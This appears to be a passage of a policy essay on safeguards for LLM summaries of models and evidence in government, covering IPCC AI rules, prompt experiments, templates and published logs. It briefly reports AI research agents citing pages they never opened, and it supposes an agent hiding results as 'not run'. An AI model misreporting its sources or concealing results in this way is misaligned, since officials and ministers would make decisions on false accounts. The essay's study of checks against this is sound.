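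The experts noticed implicit relationships and assumptions that the LLMs missed. Turobov and Coyle had to write the rules the script used to reduce 57 themes to nine, so it was less automatic than it looked, and different rules could have produced different themes. An LLM describing an ensemble would need similar rules for grouping runs. A rule that put the few worst runs into a broad middle group would hide them, even if the LLM described each group accurately.

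Turobov and Coyle recommend that analysts develop the themes after an LLM has done the first labelling, and that a senior official approve the method. They also recommend a written protocol for every product, including a requirement that each label be accompanied by a quotation. These steps take staff time, and sending documents to a commercial LLM may break a department's data rules.

None of these cases involved model results, and in December 2024 the Treasury was still only exploring PolicyEngine.

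### The case for wider use

Laura Gilbert, a former government official, argues for new tools on the grounds that policy often has little connection to evidence. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) recalls watching four men in Downing Street produce a policy overnight, over pizza and beer, for announcement the next morning. Even a flawed AI summary of the evidence could be an improvement on that process.

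Gilbert's two main examples support this argument unevenly. In 2014, without running a pilot, the Ministry of Justice split the probation service and gave part of it to private companies, which it paid according to reoffending rates. Reoffending data take two years to arrive and can't be attributed to one provider, so the ministry was paying for results nobody could measure properly. Ending the contracts early cost £467 million. But probation staff objected at the time and ministers went ahead anyway, so a better summary might have changed nothing.

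The other example is more promising for AI. In 2022 the ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", and Gilbert presumes that the people responsible had not read sixty years of research on how labels affect offenders. An LLM could have found much of this research quickly, but it would have needed to summarise it carefully. Gilbert notes that there is mixed evidence that calling people criminals makes them offend, and stronger evidence that labels change how others treat them. An LLM that overgeneralises could easily merge the two claims.

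### What the IPCC allows

The climate literature doubles roughly every five to six years, so the IPCC has more reason than most bodies to want help with reading, but its current rules on AI are restrictive. Chapter teams working on its special report on cities, the first product of the seventh assessment, may use AI for tasks such as searching, translating and organising data if they document it. They should not use it to write assessment text, draw scientific conclusions, create summaries or develop figures. Each team must declare its use of AI, and support staff check all submitted material for AI use.

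These rules appear in the background paper for the IPCC's *Workshop on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems, Workshop on Methods of Assessment* (2026), held in Reading in February. Members of the steering committee wrote the paper, and the IPCC neither reviewed nor endorsed it. The leaders of the report on cities planned to adopt the workshop's recommendations where possible. A comprehensive AI policy would need the consensus of the IPCC's member governments.

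The paper also lists seven things that AI "cannot do": replace expert judgement of a study's quality, assess causation or resolve real scientific disagreement, understand context beyond its training data, assign confidence or likelihood ratings, settle questions of value, ensure its own transparency, and work without human direction. According to the paper, incremental improvements won't remove these limits because the limits "reflect the inherent architecture" of the systems.

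Recent results contradict parts of that claim. The paper argues that an AI system trained on literature from before 2020 can't meaningfully assess climate phenomena first seen in 2024 or 2025, but an LLM can read new papers if someone supplies them. The paper also says that AI can't recognise when an entire approach is flawed, yet Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the human experts in TasteVal. Although those tasks were much narrower than a climate assessment, an architectural limit should have appeared in them too.

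The evidence shows that AI models have assigned confidence ratings poorly, but not that they are unable to do it well. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the IPCC's own ratings only about half the time, but more often than non-experts did. A fairer comparison would have climate scientists who had not worked on those chapters rate the same sentences, because experts may also disagree. The IPCC workshop paper lists "confidence calibration" among the relevant tasks for small, specialised language models.

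The point about transparency is partly right. A developer can change an LLM without much notice, so the same question may get a different answer next year. The IPCC could avoid this by keeping a copy of an LLM with published parameters, but nobody could fully explain why that LLM had classified a particular paper as irrelevant.

The limit on questions of value should last longest because it doesn't depend on an LLM's architecture. A better LLM might write a fairer account of who gains and loses from a policy, but governments haven't authorized it to decide whose losses belong in the opening sentence. That is a good reason to keep people in charge of the Summary for Policymakers. The other limits are claims about performance, which the IPCC could test and retest as LLMs change.

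### Rival AI-written assessments

People outside the IPCC can use AI to summarise the climate literature, whatever the IPCC decides about its own use. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures, as thought experiments rather than predictions, that depend on how far society accepts AI and how much AI does on its own.

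| | Society accepts AI | Society resists AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI works largely on its own** | AI agents search the literature, update drafts and read the reports for their users | Critics use any sign of AI to discredit the IPCC |
| **People direct the AI** | Many people consider AI summaries more reliable than human ones | Authors limit their use of AI and struggle with the volume of papers |

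In the scenario where people direct AI and trust what it writes, groups with political aims produce rival "shadow" versions of an IPCC report from the same papers, and readers choose the version they like. Governments also bring AI systems to the approval meeting to check how far the draft summary departs from the full report.

That last use could be valuable, because an LLM could point out an omission within minutes, such as the income-group figures that delegates cut in 2014. But rival summaries could also make selective omission much easier, because a group could generate fifty accurate versions and publish the one that best suits its case. Buck and colleagues do not estimate which effect would be larger.

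An official IPCC chatbot would give users a common source, but two policymakers who asked it about melting permafrost could get slightly different answers. Settings that make the answers more predictable would not make them more faithful to the science, so if the chatbot misrepresented a finding, everyone who asked about it would get the same error.

### Prompts and other changes to the LLM

Researchers have measured the effects of prompts more directly than those of most other safeguards. Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies on three small LLMs. Three were for checking news stories, and the other 15 aimed to make summaries keep the source's tone or cover its parts more evenly. Some changed only the prompt, while others split or reordered the source or altered how the LLM picked each word.

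The table shows some of the results for product reviews. The first number in each cell is the percentage of summaries that changed the tone of their source, and the second is the percentage that were noticeably closer to the beginning of the source than to its middle.

| Remedy | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 / 7.4 | 14.5 / 7.0 | 34.5 / 5.4 |
| Tell the LLM to be unbiased | 24.0 / 19.7 | 15.2 / 22.9 | 25.5 / 14.5 |
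| Summarise each third separately | 20.7 / 15.4 | 15.1 / 15.1 | 22.6 / 11.2 |
| Make negative words less likely | 18.9 / 17.3 | 13.6 / 18.4 | 25.0 / 9.8 |

For these reviews, all 15 remedies made Llama 3.2 3B change the tone more often and Phi-3 mini change it less often. A ministry that tested a remedy on one LLM would therefore learn little about its effect on another. Emphasis on the beginning of the source got worse in 89 of the 90 combinations of remedy, LLM and type of text. Such a uniform result may partly reflect another difference between the treated and untreated summaries, such as length. Summarising each third of the source separately did bring Llama 3 8B's summaries closer in meaning to every part of it, but required several passes through the LLM instead of one.

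Making negative words less likely gave the best result on tone for Llama 3 8B, but it prevented only nine changes per thousand reviews. It would be a bad choice for summarizing an epidemic model's results, because it could make the LLM less likely to mention deaths.

Asking an LLM to state its confidence was no more dependable. In the fact-checking test, doing so made the two weakest LLMs more accurate. But Llama 3 8B labelled at least 98% of its answers "high" confidence, even though it judged both the true and the false version of a story correctly less than a fifth of the time.

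Lee et al. and Du et al. reduced but did not eliminate errors by using prompts that named what to keep, such as context or hedges. A general request to avoid inaccuracies made several older LLMs overgeneralise more. For a modelling report, the prompt should probably ask for each range and condition by name. Such a prompt takes little effort to write, but someone has to test it again whenever the LLM changes.

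### Disclosure and human review

Labelling text as AI-written is easy, but an experiment on public opinion found that the label barely changed how persuasive the text was. Disclosure can do more when it reaches someone who knows the source. An asylum claimant, for example, is the person most likely to notice that a summary of their case omits an important fact. But the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants that it has used AI in considering their claims, and Illingworth reports that they can correct the interview record but can't see the summary.

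Modellers can check a summary of their model against what they actually modelled. When the Covid-19 inquiry misdescribed the scenario behind its figure of 23,000 deaths, the regulator had to ask Neil Ferguson what he had modelled. Their review can catch overgeneralisation, missing conditions and wrong scenarios, including some errors that readers could not find from the written report alone. It is less effective against misleading framing, because modellers may want their own result to be prominent. They should be able to correct a briefing's meaning, but should not make the final decision about what it emphasises.

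The asylum pilot comes closest to measuring what such reviewers catch. Its specialists rejected 9% of the summaries, but nobody measured how many faulty ones they let through. Reading every source would take a lot of staff time at the Home Office, which handles tens of thousands of cases every few months, but a ministry that receives one epidemic briefing a week could do it. Checking a sample takes less work and shows how often an LLM fails, but a minister could still receive a faulty summary that nobody checked.

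### A fixed template

A template tells the LLM which facts to include before anyone knows the results. It is aimed at selective omission. For the invented epidemic with three closure options, it might produce this:

| | No measures | Partial closures | Full closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median deaths | 12,000 | 7,000 | 4,000 |
| 90% range | 4,000 to 31,000 | 2,500 to 19,000 | 1,500 to 11,000 |
| Chance of more than 20,000 deaths, the hospital limit | About 1 in 5 | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 |
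| Cost of closures | None | 3 billion | 9 billion |
| Main argument against | Hospitals may not cope | 3,000 more deaths than full closure, comparing medians | 6 billion more than partial closures |
| Model runs | 1 to 500 | 501 to 1,000 | 1,001 to 1,500 |

Below the table, the LLM would have to name the most important assumption, such as that people change their behaviour only when ordered to. It would also list effects the model leaves out, such as lost schooling, and options nobody modelled, such as closing workplaces but not schools. The template would include any option that officials rejected before the modelling began, along with their reason.

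Here the minister can see that doing nothing has a one in five chance of overwhelming the hospitals, whereas the medians alone made it look safe. If an AI agent had never simulated partial closures, it would have to write "not run" in that column. Software can check each "not run" or "not calculated" against the record of runs, and each number against the model's output, which makes it harder to hide a result by reporting it as unknown.

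The template still gives more weight to some concerns than others. Its row about hospital capacity draws attention to the danger of doing nothing, while a row about lost school days would make closures look worse. The minister and the modellers can at least agree on the rows before the results arrive, so that nobody picks them to suit an option. The table and its notes would fill much of a one-page briefing, and a standard set of rows may not suit an unusual crisis.

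The experiments described earlier support parts of this design, such as printing numerical ranges and restoring missing context, but none tested a whole template. Officials might still read only the sentence above the table, so the trial described earlier should include a version with the full template.

### Links, second summaries and published logs

Linking each sentence in a summary to the model run it came from would help reviewers find invented numbers and mislabelled scenarios. The link should identify the model version, its assumptions and the individual runs. The Home Office left references out of its pilot summaries to keep the tool simple, and some officials said this limited the time they saved. Only 42% of the 26 survey respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information.

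But a link is only useful if someone follows it. AI research agents have cited many pages they never opened, so software should check that the linked model run contains the number in the sentence. Even with this check, links don't reveal results that the summary leaves out.

Comparing two independently written summaries could reveal omissions, because a reader can ask why one contains something the other lacks. This works better if the two writers make different mistakes. If each summary has a 40% chance of omitting the range, and the omissions are independent, both will omit it 16% of the time. If two LLMs omit it from the same reports, both will omit it 40% of the time. In the closure example, a minister could read in the two summaries that full closure cuts deaths by two thirds and that each further death averted costs 2 million, but not that doing nothing might overwhelm the hospitals.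 A person and an LLM would probably make a better pair than two LLMs, but the person would have to read the whole report. Either pair would give the minister twice as much to read. None of the experiments described so far tested how this safeguard affects decisions.

Publishing prompts and logs is meant to expose slanted instructions and stop officials from regenerating summaries until they get one they like. It has not been tested as a way to improve decisions, and the Home Office has resisted it. Open Rights Group reports that the department refused to release the prompts for its asylum tools and had not listed the tools in the government's public register of algorithms. In a separate case, the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, ruled in June 2026 that the department could withhold information about its evaluation of the pilots (ICO's *Secretary of State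 for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). The Home Office had relied on exemptions for policy still in development and for information received in confidence.

Governments have a stronger confidentiality reason to withhold logs than prompts, since a log may contain interviews or advice to ministers. A government could show the logs only to an outside auditor and publish the prompt, along with the LLM's results on a standard set of old reports.
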